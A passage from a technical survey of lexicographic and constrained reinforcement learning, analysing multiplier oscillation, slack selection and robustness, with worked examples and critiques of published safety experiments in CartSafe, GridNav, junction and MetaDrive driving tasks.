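k_1 is already the best value the network can reach on the first objective, so no policy it can represent satisfies the stricter constraint once τ is below ξ. Λ is then infinite and the bound is vacuous. In the repeated two-action task with γ = 0.99 and an error ε_θ of 0.001, ξ is 0.1, and a slack of t^(−0.9) falls below ξ at the 13th update. To keep the bound finite, a designer has to stop the slack from shrinking before it reaches ξ, and then add the remaining slack to ε_i.

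### A policy that does not settle

Fixing the slack brings back a different problem in step 4. The proof assumes the policy has reached θ*(λ), its best response to the current multipliers, and requires this response to change smoothly with λ. In the two-action task with a slack of 0.02, the best response jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 10.

The multiplier λ is driven to 10 from both sides. It rises when p = 1, because safety is 0.08 below the limit, and falls a quarter as fast when p = 0, because safety is 0.02 above it. The policy therefore takes the quick action a fifth of the time on average, which is the right amount. But at λ = 10 every p maximises the Lagrangian, so nothing in the updates makes p settle at 0.2.

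Updating the multiplier more slowly does not fix this. With small steps and exact gradients, p and λ oscillate like a weight on a spring. Reducing the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's is like weakening the spring, so the swings become slower and wider. Each tenfold reduction in this ratio widens the swing in p by a factor of about 1.8, until p reaches 0. From then on, p swings between 0 and about 0.4.

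*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* contains an example with the same difficulty. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability in every state solves the problem. If both multipliers are below 1, maximising the Lagrangian keeps the agent at the base as much as possible, which is half the time. If either is above 1, it keeps the agent in the region with the larger multiplier forever. The correct policy maximises the Lagrangian only when both multipliers equal 1, and then every other policy does too.

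The paper trained a policy on this task with simultaneous gradient steps on the policy and the multipliers for 400,000 runs of 10 steps. The policy kept switching between extremes. It also reacted late. One multiplier passed 1 at around run 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until around run 390,000. Over all of training, the agent divided its time correctly, but a user who stopped training and deployed the current policy would have had one that ignored a requirement.

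Such problems are common because constrained tasks often need some randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In the two-action task, M is 1 and the extra action is the quick one. At the optimal multipliers, the policy with the extra action ties with deterministic ones, and this tie lets the updates drift.

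The problem diminishes as the slack τ goes to zero, because the target for p is 10τ and a swing between 0 and twice the target shrinks with it. A strict lexicographic problem in a finite MDP with a common discount always has a deterministic solution, so the algorithm doesn't have to maintain a stochastic policy.

### Averaging, regularisation and state augmentation

The simplest remedy for a fixed slack is to average the policies from the whole run. In the two-action task this gives p = 0.2. With neural networks, though, averaging the parameters does not average the policies, as the example with θ = 10 and θ = −10 showed. An implementer can instead store many past policies and pick one at random for each run, but *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls storing the whole sequence impractical. Ding and colleagues add that the average can be good even when individual policies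 violate the constraint, which matters if safety is critical.

Their own first method changes the Lagrangian so that it has a single, stable saddle point. It adds ρ(H + λ²/2), where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and ρ is a small constant. In the two-action task the best response becomes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(1 − 0.1λ)/ρ)),

which changes smoothly from 1 to 0 as λ passes 10. The policy and the multiplier can then use the same constant step size. Ding and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges, and they bound the rate.

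The extra terms shift the solution. The term in λ² pulls the multiplier down, so the policy has to violate the constraint a little to hold it up. For a safety limit of 0.98, the saddle points are:

| ρ | p | Safety | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.970 | 10.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.979 | 10.0 |

Even a value of 0.01 removes the protection completely. Ding and colleagues recommend making the constraint slightly stricter to compensate, which here means choosing ρ first and then raising the limit.

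The second method leaves the Lagrangian unchanged and uses "optimistic" gradient steps, which extrapolate from recent gradients to damp the swings. Each update shrinks the distance to a saddle point by a constant factor that depends on the problem. Both methods cap the multiplier at 1/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is again the margin of some safe policy. If slack supplies that margin, the cap rises as the slack shrinks.

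State augmentation makes use of the switching. The agent learns a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and it keeps updating the multipliers after training. In the repeated two-action task, it would take the quick action whenever λ is below 10. One quick step raises λ by as much as four careful steps lower it, so the agent acts quickly on every fifth step. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that such an agent satisfies its constraints in the long run with probability one. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the multiplier's step size and B is the largest gap between a reward and its threshold. With B = 0.08 and η = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.00003.

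In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it suits a robot that works continuously better than one that performs many short, separate tasks. The agent also needs to measure its safety after deployment to update λ.

Later methods feed the agent a running total of its constraint signal instead of a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues (2022) gave such an agent a reward of minus infinity once the total passed the limit, which aims to satisfy the constraint in virtually every run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which applies a bounded penalty equal to the change in a smooth function of the total. Over a run, the function's intermediate values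 cancel and only the first and last remain, which makes the agent's total violation easier to bound.

All these methods handle constraints with given thresholds. To use one for a lexicographic problem, an implementer would have to apply it level by level and take each threshold from the reference values of the levels above.

### More than two timescales

PB-LRL with two objectives already has six learning rates, counting the multipliers' initial rate η^0, but Skalse and colleagues refer to a textbook treatment of the two-speed argument for the details. Deb and Bhatnagar's *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gave the first general conditions under which any number of such updates stay bounded and converge. For each of N variables with its own step size, they hold the slower variables fixed and replace the faster ones with their equilibria. The resulting differential equation must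 have a single equilibrium that attracts every starting point, and this equilibrium must be a Lipschitz function of the slower variables. If both requirements hold and the updates stay bounded, all N variables converge with probability one.

They also prove that the variables stay bounded instead of assuming it, using similar conditions on rescaled equations that describe how the updates behave when the variables are very large. PB-LRL keeps θ bounded by projection, but it only keeps the multipliers nonnegative and sets no upper limit on them. A general boundedness theorem would therefore be useful here, but its conditions cannot hold in the curved example, where the multiplier has to grow without bound.

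The requirement of a single equilibrium fits lexicographic problems badly. Under strict order, the lower objectives influence the policy only when many policies maximize the first objective, K_1, and then the fastest policy update has many equilibria. The Lipschitz condition also fails in the two-action task, as it does in the two-speed theorem.

PB-LRL also differs from their setting in that it has a single θ, which it moves at m different speeds at once. In step 3, the proof treats the policy at level 2 as if it followed only the gradient of L_2, but the update also contains β^1∇K_1. This term grows without limit relative to β^2 unless ∇K_1 is zero. Late in training, it holds θ close to the policies where K_1 is stationary, and the second objective can only move θ among those.

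Suppose the two-action task had a third action with safety 1 and reward 0.5. The policy would first learn to avoid the quick action, then shift slowly from the original careful action to the new one. The new action is the correct strict lexicographic solution, and the policy would reach it with every multiplier at zero. This term also keeps x small in the curved example. With the step sizes β^1 = t^(−0.65) and β^2 = t^(−0.85), x is about 0.03 after a million updates instead of 0.2, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the ratio β^1/β^2.

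A sounder proof for vanishing slack could start from this effect. It would need a theorem that covers fast updates settling on a whole set of equilibria while slower updates move along that set. Deb and Bhatnagar's conditions exclude this case. The proof would also have to show that the policy does not get stuck at stationary points of K_1 that are not maxima. For a fixed slack, the same effect is an obstacle because it eventually pushes the policy back to the strict solution, as happened in the earlier runs of the two-action task.

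## Results in safety-first tasks

The convergence theorem does not cover finite training runs, so only experiments can show how LA2C and LPPO behave in them. Skalse and colleagues tested both algorithms on three small simulated tasks, each with a reward for performance and a cost for unsafe behaviour. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward in one task and were too cautious in another. In the third, no algorithm learned to be safe. A later driving study gives more precise measurements.

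### The 2022 comparison

The lexicographic agents had to minimise the cost and, subject to that, maximise the reward. They included LA2C, LPPO and LDQN, a value-based version in which a neural network estimates the value of each action and a filter then removes actions, taking the objectives in order of priority. The three constrained baselines had fixed limits instead. RCPO keeps the average cost below a limit. AproPO, introduced by Miryoosefi and colleagues in 2019, looks for a policy whose average reward and cost both lie within given ranges. VaR_AC, the actor-critic of Chow and colleagues, uses a chance constraint.

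| Task | RCPO: average cost | AproPO: average reward and cost | VaR_AC: cost in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | at most 10 | 90 to 350, and 0 to 10 | below 10 |
| GridNav | at most 5 | 90 to 100, and 0 to 5 | below 5 |
| Intersection | at most 1 | 9 to 10, and 0 to 1 | below 1 |

With these limits, RCPO's objective in CartSafe gives no incentive to reduce average cost below 10, and AproPO's gives none to raise reward above 90. Either algorithm could therefore look worse than a lexicographic agent even when it meets its target. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms produce slightly different kinds of policies, but consider them similar enough to compare.

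Each algorithm ran ten times in each task. The paper plots average reward and cost during training but has no table of final values, so a reader can rank the algorithms without knowing the exact differences between them. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 24 neurons in CartSafe, two of 512 in Intersection and no hidden layer in GridNav.

### CartSafe: safe policies with little reward

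In CartSafe, the pole-balancing task, the agent earns more reward the higher the pole is. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among the safe ones, LDQN earned the most reward, roughly as much as the ordinary single-reward algorithms DQN and A2C. RCPO and AproPO came next, and LA2C and LPPO came last.

Skalse and colleagues explain that LA2C and LPPO gain less reward because they minimise cost more aggressively. But they note that some policies in CartSafe earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region. A lexicographically optimal agent would find one of these, so prioritising safety cannot by itself explain why LA2C and LPPO made little progress on reward after achieving the safety objective.

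One possible cause is the multiplier, since a policy becomes overly conservative if its multiplier reacts too aggressively to violations, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The step sizes could have the same effect, because the schedule in the theorem keeps shrinking the second objective's steps relative to the first's. A large relative weight on safety does harm even when the agent is already safe, because it amplifies noise in the safety gradient. The paper does not report the multipliers or the combined weights, so it is unclear which was responsible.

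Plots of the individual policies show differences that the average curves hide. LA2C and LPPO were good at staying inside the safe region, while LDQN sometimes strayed outside it. Some RCPO runs produced safe but overly cautious policies, and others produced policies that earned more reward but sometimes left the region. Averaging such runs can be misleading. If five policies had a cost of 0 and five had a cost of 20, their average would meet RCPO's limit of 10 even though half of them exceeded it.

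The comparison of simultaneous and sequential training also used CartSafe. This task has only two objectives, so sequential training needs only two stages and simultaneous training could save little time. A task with five or ten ranked objectives would better test the claimed advantage. The same experiment ran LA2C and LPPO with and without second-order derivatives in the loss, which made only a modest difference. LA2C earned more reward than LPPO.

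### GridNav: the safest agent stayed near the start

GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. The agent earns more for reaching the goal quickly and incurs a cost for entering an unsafe square. At every step, it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction.

LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward here, with about the same safety as RCPO and VaR_AC. VaR_AC also earned a fairly high reward. RCPO wandered around the grid and reached the goal only sometimes, and AproPO did poorly on both measures. LDQN was the safest, but it mostly stayed around the starting square and earned no reward.

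Under strict lexicographic order, LDQN has the best result, because a lower cost outranks any amount of reward. The random moves make the conflict between cost and reward hard to avoid. Suppose the route to the goal passes ten squares that each have one unsafe neighbour, and that a random move is equally likely to go in any of four directions. The agent then has a 2.5% chance of landing on an unsafe square at each of the ten, or about 22% over the whole route. Staying near the start, away from the unsafe squares, avoids this risk, so strict priority for safety favours it.

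LDQN had some slack in GridNav, equal to 5% of the value of the best action. But where the expected cost is close to zero, the slack is too, so the agent can accept almost none of the risk of travelling. A designer who prefers the policies of LA2C and LPPO in this task would do better to choose a positive slack on safety than to rely on an algorithm falling short of the strict optimum.

### Intersection: when failing gracefully is a fault

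In Intersection, the agent drives a car through a junction with dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a random agent. The algorithms still learned to earn more reward, and among the constrained ones LA2C and RCPO earned the most, roughly matching DQN and A2C. Skalse and colleagues conclude that lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" because they optimise the second objective if the first is too difficult.

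The algorithm's convergence check can produce this behaviour. If training makes no progress on safety, the check can classify the flat curve as convergence, as in the two-action task. The agent then records the safety of a random driver as its reference value, and the constraint lets it pursue the reward as long as it doesn't become noticeably less safe than that.

The experiment does not show this is an advantage over fixed limits, because RCPO earned about as much reward as LA2C. RCPO's limit may have had no effect. If a run ends at the first collision, the average number of collisions cannot exceed 1, so every policy meets the limit. A limit that no policy could meet would have been a better test, because RCPO's multiplier would have kept rising until the penalty outweighed the reward. The match with A2C is also discouraging, since it suggests LA2C did about as well as an agent that ignored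 collisions.

Whether a designer should want an agent to pursue its second objective after the first has failed depends on why the first failed. Suppose a planetary rover's first objective is to protect a wheel, and the wheel has already broken. All policies now tie on that objective, so the rover should continue its survey, as lexicographic order requires. In the junction task, safer policies probably exist, because a car that stops before the junction should avoid most collisions unless other cars run into it. An agent that has failed to learn even this should stay parked rather than drive on to pursue the second objective.

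*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares lexicographic order with limits and penalties in a simpler navigation problem, where the risk is the share of the path inside an unsafe region. Exact lexicographic optimisation selects the path with the lowest risk, while a penalty or a nonzero limit leads to a shortcut through the region. A limit of zero gives the same safe path as lexicographic order. If every path crossed the unsafe region, no path would satisfy a limit of zero, which would alert the designer, whereas lexicographic optimisation would return the least risky path without warning.

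A separate threshold can warn the designer if the agent is still unsafe after the first stage. Suppose the agent collides in 40% of its runs at that point, and this rate becomes the reference value. With a slack of 2 percentage points, the constraint then allows collisions in 42% of runs. If the task requires a rate of at most 1%, the designer can check the reference value against that limit, and stop training or refuse to deploy the agent if the value is too high. This check works only if the reference value is an estimate of the actual collision rate, which the A2C and PPO training objectives are not.

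### Learning time with more objectives

Skalse and colleagues tested how learning time grows with the number of rewards. For each trial, they generated 30 random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions. They ran LA2C, LPPO and three value-based algorithms on these problems and counted the episodes until the average reward per episode stabilized. Learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards, which they take as evidence that the algorithms can handle many objectives.

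The test measures when a policy stops changing, even if the policy is not lexicographically optimal. By this measure, the agent that spent its first 100,000 updates on the quick action in the two-action task would have converged to the wrong action almost immediately.

Random problems may also make extra objectives easier to handle than they are in practice. Random rewards rarely produce exact ties, so the first few objectives tend to determine most of the policy. The tenth then adds little to learn, so learning time should grow little. A better test would count how often each algorithm finds the best policy on problems where that policy is known and depends on every objective.

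The policies in this test were also much simpler than those in the safety tasks. The network had no hidden layers and received the state as a vector with a single 1 marking the current state, so it amounted to a table with one number for each state and action, or 2,048 numbers for 512 states. The test therefore covers long rankings but not large networks.

### Driving with ranked objectives

Driving suits ranked objectives because collisions, traffic rules, comfort and speed differ clearly in importance. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) combined a deep Q-network with thresholds on the higher-ranked objectives. The agent learned to drive on multi-lane roads and through intersections, yielding and changing lanes according to traffic rules.

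Zhang, Lin and colleagues applied the idea to an actor-critic in *Lexicographic Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2023). Their algorithm is also called LPPO, but it differs from the 2022 version. It filters the available actions for one objective after another, much like the 2015 planner's filter on single decisions. As *LPPG-RL* points out, this requires a list of all candidate actions, so the method can choose between changing lanes and braking but not pick an exact steering angle from a continuous range.

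The 2022 LPPO does not have this restriction. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Safety embedding*, used it to control a car's steering and throttle in the MetaDrive simulator. The task reward favours speed and progress towards the goal. At each step, the safety reward gives up to 0.5 for driving in the rightmost lane and up to 0.125 for staying centred in the lane. It subtracts up to 0.7 for driving below 20 km/h, so that standing still is not the safest choice. Crashing or leaving the road incurs a penalty of 2,000 and ends the run.

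Three agents with different random seeds trained for 45 million steps each. During training, the weight on safety rose to about 5.7 times the weight on the task, with little variation between seeds. Ordinary PPO agents then trained with a fixed sum of the two rewards that used this final weight, on the same road and on a harder one with an extra lane and obstacle.

| | LPPO | PPO with fixed weights, same road | PPO with fixed weights, harder road |
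|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a crash | 98.7% | 100% | 98% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.7% | 0% | 98% |
| Average speed (km/h) | 20.8 | 7.5 | 33.4 |
| Average steps (limit 1,100) | 998 | 1,100 | 651 |
| Rightmost-lane score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0 |

If each of the three LPPO agents drove 100 evaluation runs, the first column means four crashes in 300 runs. The car met both objectives in nearly all of these runs, although it drove barely above the minimum speed.

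The PPO agents on the same road never crashed, but they drove too slowly to reach the goal in time. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues suggest that these agents had converged to a local optimum, and their measurements support this. At a steady 7.5 km/h, the slow policy earns a safety reward of about 0.09 per step after the speed penalty, while the LPPO policy earns about 0.28, even after allowing for its crashes. The LPPO policy also does better on the task, so it would score higher on the sum that the PPO agents were trained to maximise, and the final weight therefore does not explain their slow driving.

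How the agents came to face that weight probably mattered. The LPPO agents began with a lower weight on safety and could learn to drive before it rose, while the PPO agents faced the full weight from the start, a risk Tessler and colleagues warned about. But a fixed weight did not always trap the agents. On the harder road, they reached the goal in 98% of runs, though they completely ignored the lane rule to do so. LPPO would not have given crashes strict priority over lane position either, because the safety reward adds the two together. A designer who wants that priority has to make them separate objectives.

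This version of LPPO also measures slack differently, from a recent average of the safety loss. Its multiplier rises when the current loss exceeds that average by more than the slack, so the reference value moves with the policy. Suppose the average covers the last 100 updates and safety falls by 0.0001 per update. Current safety is about 0.005 below the average, well within a slack of 0.02, but after 1,000 updates it has fallen by 0.1. A reference value that stays fixed after convergence would reveal this decline.

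The study trained its LPPO agents on one road, in a simulator without randomness, and did not run a constrained algorithm for comparison. It therefore shows that LPPO can learn continuous control, but not that it does so better than RCPO would. The 98.7% figure also does not measure safety during the 45 million training steps, when LPPO places no limit on crashes. LPPO did worse in the two-dimensional navigation tasks of *LPPG-RL*, where it failed to avoid the obstacle.

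## How the size of the slack changes the outcome

The designer of a lexicographic agent has to decide how much of the first return to give up. Most of the experiments above used only one setting per task, so theory offers more guidance, at least for two objectives. With three or more, a small slack on the highest-ranked objective can have large effects on the lowest-ranked ones.

### What a unit of slack buys

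Let J_1* be the best attainable first return. The best second return that a slack of τ permits is

F(τ) = max { J_2(π) : J_1(π) ≥ J_1* − τ }.

Paternain and colleagues use the same function, with the sign of τ reversed, to prove that the duality gap is zero, and they call it the perturbation function. In a finite MDP with stochastic policies and a common discount factor, the function has three useful properties.

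It never decreases, because every policy that satisfies a small slack also satisfies a larger one.

It is also concave, because averaging the discounted visit counts of two policies averages their returns too.

Finally, the slope of F is the Lagrange multiplier. Let λ be the optimal multiplier at slack τ. Because the duality gap is zero, no policy has a Lagrangian J_2 + λ(J_1 − J_1* + τ) above F(τ). Now apply this to the best policy for some other slack τ′. Its J_2 is F(τ′) and its J_1 is at least J_1* − τ′, which gives

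F(τ′) ≤ F(τ) + λ(τ′ − τ).

A straight line of slope λ therefore touches F at τ and never passes below F. Economists call this slope a shadow price. ISEG's lecture slides *Duality and Sensitivity Analysis* describe it as the rate at which the best value of a linear program changes with the limit in a constraint.

In the two-action task, F(τ) equals 10τ until the slack τ reaches 0.1, then stays at 1. The multiplier is 10 below that point and 0 above it. At τ = 0.1, any multiplier between 0 and 10 is optimal.

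In larger finite problems, the graph of best reward against slack has more corners. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the optimisation software's documentation, notes that the best value of a linear program is piecewise linear in each constraint limit. Suppose the two-action task had a third, brisk action with safety 0.98 and reward 0.6. The best policy would mix the careful and brisk actions when the slack is small, and the brisk and quick actions when it is larger.

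| Slack τ | Best J_2 | Reward gained per further unit of slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Giving up the first 0.02 of safety raises reward by 0.6, and giving up the next 0.02 raises it by only 0.1. Concavity rules out the reverse pattern, in which reward rises slowly at first and then faster as the slack grows. If a small slack brings no benefit and the designer has no reason to doubt the training, there is no need to try larger ones.

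A few training runs can also bound the second return for slacks between those tested. If slacks of 0.02 and 0.1 yield second returns of 0.6 and 1, a slack of 0.05 must yield at least 0.75, the value on the straight line between the two points, and at most 1. If a run at 0.05 yields only 0.5, it has not converged to the best policy.

A single run with a constant slack also gives a rough estimate of the slope. In PB-LRL, that estimate is the ratio of the total weights, c^1/c^2, not the multiplier λ_1 alone. In the earlier run with constant step sizes, the ratio settled around 10, the true slope, while λ_1 stayed around 6.

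These properties can fail without their assumptions. With deterministic policies, F in the two-action task is 0 for every slack below 0.1 and then jumps to 1. Different discount factors can break concavity too. In the earlier example of the agent that can leave a room, slacks of 0, 0.5 and 1 give second returns of 1, 2.5 and 10, so the second half of the slack raises the second return five times as much as the first half. With continuous states, the slope of F at zero slack can be infinite, which is why multipliers may grow without bound as the slack approaches zero.

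### Letting the slope choose the slack

One could use the slope to set the slack automatically. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies a rule from Hounie and colleagues (2023) to limits on forecasting error that may be too strict to meet. The designer specifies a cost for relaxing each limit, and training relaxes the limit until the marginal gain in the objective equals the marginal cost.

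Suppose a designer assigns a penalty of 250τ² to giving up τ of safety, so the marginal penalty is 500τ. In the two-action task, the marginal gain is 10, and the rule gives a slack of 0.02. If the quick action earned 3 instead of 1, the marginal gain would be 30 and the slack would rise to 0.06.

This is sensible for forecasting errors, but it reintroduces the exchange rate between objectives that ranking them was meant to avoid. If the quick action's reward were a million, the rule would set the slack to 0.1, and the agent would always take the less safe action. Fixing the slack at 0.02 in advance limits the loss of safety to 0.02, however large the reward. The rule is better suited to lower-ranked objectives, such as comfort and speed, where the designer is willing to trade one for the other.

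### Why a third objective has no such guarantee

Suppose an agent can choose between two policies, X and Y, or a random mixture of them. X has returns of 1.00, 0 and 1 on three ranked objectives, and Y has 0.98, 0.5 and 0. Strict order selects X because its first return is higher. A slack of 0.02 on the first objective makes Y permissible, and the agent then selects Y because it has the highest second return. This raises the second return by 0.5 and lowers the third from 1 to 0.

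| Slack on J_1 | Slack on J_2 | Probability of Y | J_1 | J_2 | J_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.984 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The size of the slack does not limit this loss. If X had a third return of a million, an agent with a slack of 0.02 would still choose Y and lose the million. The gain on the second objective does not have to be large either. If Y's second return were 0.001, the agent would give up the whole third return for a difference the designer might never notice.

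Skalse and colleagues met the same obstacle in the theory of their value-based agent. They prove that, with a constant tolerance τ on each decision, the agent's first two returns are at most τ/(1 − γ) below those of a strict lexicographic optimum. They add that the result cannot extend to a third return without further assumptions. Tolerance on the first objective only adds to the actions available for the second, so the best attainable second return cannot fall, but the added actions may have any value on the third objective.

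Slack on whole policies, as in PB-LRL, has the same limitation. The benchmark for the third return depends on the first two slacks and can be far below or far above what strict order would have achieved. If Y's third return were 2, the slack on the first objective would benefit both lower objectives.

A designer with three or more objectives should therefore give every level except the last a slack large enough to cover differences that do not matter. In the version where Y gains only 0.001 on the second objective, a slack of 0.001 on that objective is enough to restore X and its third return. Checking how J_3 responds to changes in the slack on J_1 is also worthwhile, since F does not describe that response.

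### Absolute and proportional slack

An absolute slack is a fixed number in the units of the reward, so changing the units changes how much loss it permits. If the designer of the two-action task switches to measuring safety in percent but leaves the slack at 0.02, the agent may lose only 0.02 percentage points of safety. The maximum permitted probability of the quick action then drops from 0.2 to 0.002.

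An absolute tolerance is also hard to choose for the value-based agent. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem for this agent guarantees strict lexicographic optimality if the tolerance is positive but, for every objective, smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state. They call this condition quite strong, because the designer generally cannot know that difference beforehand. Taken literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, because the smallest difference is then zero and no positive tolerance is small enough. But strict lexicographic order uses the second objective only when actions tie exactly on the first. Presumably the condition should cover only pairs of actions whose values differ.

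When the scale of the reward is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest a proportional tolerance, σ times the absolute value of the best action's estimate, with σ between 0 and 1. Their safety experiments used 0.1% in CartSafe and 5% in the other two tasks. The settings they list omit the absolute value, which matters for costs, which are negative rewards. If the best action has a value of −2, a 5% tolerance without the absolute value is −0.1, so the filter keeps only actions with values of at least −1.9, and no action qualifies.

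Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the effect of a proportional slack, but adding a constant does, even though neither changes which policies are safer. In the two-action task, a slack of 2% is 0.02 if the careful action has a safety of 1. If the designer records the loss of safety instead, the careful action scores 0 and the quick one −0.1, so the slack is zero. Adding 10 to both original safety rewards raises the slack to 0.22, and the agent always takes the quick action.

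Measuring the slack as a share of a range avoids both problems. In the two-action task, safety runs from 0.9 to 1, so a slack of 20% is 0.02, and it allows the same policies if the units change or a constant is added. In larger tasks, the designer could use the distance between the reference value and the return of a simple baseline, such as a random policy, as the range.

Tolerances on single decisions are especially easy to set too high when they are a percentage of the best value. In the repeated two-action task with γ = 0.99, the best safety value is 100, so a 1% tolerance is τ = 1 per decision. The τ/(1 − γ) bound then permits a loss of 100, which is the entire return.

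Skalse and colleagues also mention rounding the value estimates to low precision, so that the rounding error acts as the tolerance. This is easy to implement, but the tolerance is uneven. Rounding to one decimal place makes 0.951 and 1.049 equal, although they differ by 0.098, but separates 0.949 from 0.951.

### Slack smaller than the noise

The constraint depends on both the slack and the reference value k_1, which is an estimate. In one noisy version of the two-action task, k_1 is typically off by 0.009, the error given earlier for a single batch of 32 samples.

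| Slack | k_1 | Required safety | Probability of quick action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.009 | 0.989 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.991 | 0.971 | 0.29 |
| 0.005 | 1.009 | 1.004 | no policy qualifies |
| 0.005 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.14 |

With a slack of 0.02, the noise shifts the outcome but doesn't change its general character. With a slack of 0.005, the agent may lose nearly three times the permitted amount of safety, or it may face a constraint that it cannot meet. If it cannot meet the constraint, the multiplier rises at every update without limit, because the step sizes have an infinite sum. The second objective then has almost no influence, and the growing multiplier magnifies the noise in the safety gradient.

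Recording the best batch seen so far, instead of an average, would often produce constraints that are impossible to satisfy. The highest of 100 equally noisy batches is on average about 0.022 above the true value, which is more than the slack of 0.02. It is safer to average many batches and choose a slack several times the standard error of k_1.

### Slack that shrinks

A slack that shrinks to zero seems to allow room to learn early on and still enforce strict priority in the end. For the value-based agent, Skalse and colleagues warn that the slack must not shrink faster than the value estimates converge. Otherwise the filter can keep rejecting actions that are exactly as good as the best one.

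Suppose two routes are equally safe, and the agent estimates the safety of each by averaging n samples with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.07/√n, or 0.0007 after 10,000 samples. A slack of n^(−0.9) is then 0.00025, and the filter keeps both routes about 28% of the time. After a million samples, this falls to about 4%. The rest of the time, noise determines the route and the second objective has no effect. A slack of n^(−0.4) would be 0.025 after 10,000 samples, about 35 times the gap's standard deviation, and this ratio would keep growing with n.

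Skalse and colleagues therefore advise decreasing the tolerance very slowly. They also conjecture that a tolerance tied to how fast the estimates are still changing could lead to a proof of convergence with high probability. They did not pursue this idea because it would require extra computation and theory.

For PB-LRL, their theorem requires the opposite, a slack that shrinks faster than β^m. If the step sizes are powers of t, the condition on their squares makes β^m shrink faster than 1/√t, so the slack must shrink even faster. The error of an average over t samples shrinks only as 1/√t. The slack would therefore eventually become smaller than the error even if the agent kept refining its reference values, which the published algorithm doesn't do. Late in training, the error in k_j determines what the constraint permits, and τ has little effect.

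### The slack sweep in CartSafe

In one experiment, Skalse and colleagues ran LDQN, the value-based agent, in CartSafe with absolute slacks from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They found that the slack affected performance, but that the effect was "fairly gradual".

This is mildly reassuring for designers who have to guess the slack, but it doesn't transfer to LA2C or LPPO. LDQN applies its slack to individual actions, while LA2C and LPPO apply theirs to a whole training objective through a multiplier. The paper has no comparable sweep for those two.

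CartSafe is also a weak test of slack, because some policies there earn a high reward without leaving the safe region. When the objectives hardly conflict, F is nearly flat and the choice of slack matters little. GridNav would have been more informative, because random moves make every journey there risky. The steps of 0.2 are also coarse. In the two-action task, with or without the brisk action, every change happens at slacks of 0.1 or less, so a sweep in steps of 0.2 would show one jump between its first two settings and no change afterwards.

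### Spending slack on robustness

In these examples, the slack leaves room to improve a second reward. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for robustness instead. Its method, lexicographically robust policy gradient (LRPG), puts reward first but allows a slack on it, and uses that slack to make the policy less sensitive to errors in the agent's observations.

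In this model, an agent in state x observes state y with probability T(y | x) and acts as if it were in y. The noise affects only the observation. The robustness regret is the return without noise minus the return with it. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest regret among those whose return is within ε of the best.

A one-step example shows that a small slack can be enough to make a policy robust to noise. A robot is equally likely to start in the open or beside lava. In the open, walking straight ahead earns 1 and a detour earns 0.98. Beside the lava, the detour earns 1 and walking ahead earns −10. The best policy walks ahead in the open and takes the detour beside the lava, for an average of 1. If the robot mistakes one position for the other 10% of the time, its average drops to 0.449, a regret of 0.551. Always taking the detour earns an average of 0.99 with or without noise.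 A slack of 0.01 is therefore enough for complete robustness, and a slack of 0.005 halves the regret.

The policy that always takes the detour is constant, meaning that it has the same action probabilities in every state. A constant policy is immune to any observation noise, because it ignores its observations. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use this fact to handle noise they know nothing about. During training they apply an artificial noise T̃ under which only constant policies remain unchanged. In a finite problem, it is enough that repeated application of T̃ can lead from any state to any other. The second training objective is

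K_2 = −½ Σ_x μ(x) Σ_u ( π(x, u) − π̃(x, u) )²,

where μ(x) is how often the policy visits state x, π(x, u) is its probability of action u there, and π̃ is the policy as altered by T̃. To estimate the direction of improvement, the agent samples a state y that it might confuse with x and moves its action probabilities in x towards those in y.

Their theorem assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy, and that the chosen policy gradient method converges when reward is its only objective. LRPG then converges almost surely to the policy with the highest K_2 among those that lose at most ε of reward. If the policy gradient method finds only a local optimum, LRPG's result is also only a local optimum. The printed bound on reward is K_1* ≥ K_1(θ) − ε, which every policy satisfies because K_1* is the maximum. The surrounding text makes clear that they mean K_1(θ) ≥ K_1* −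 ε.

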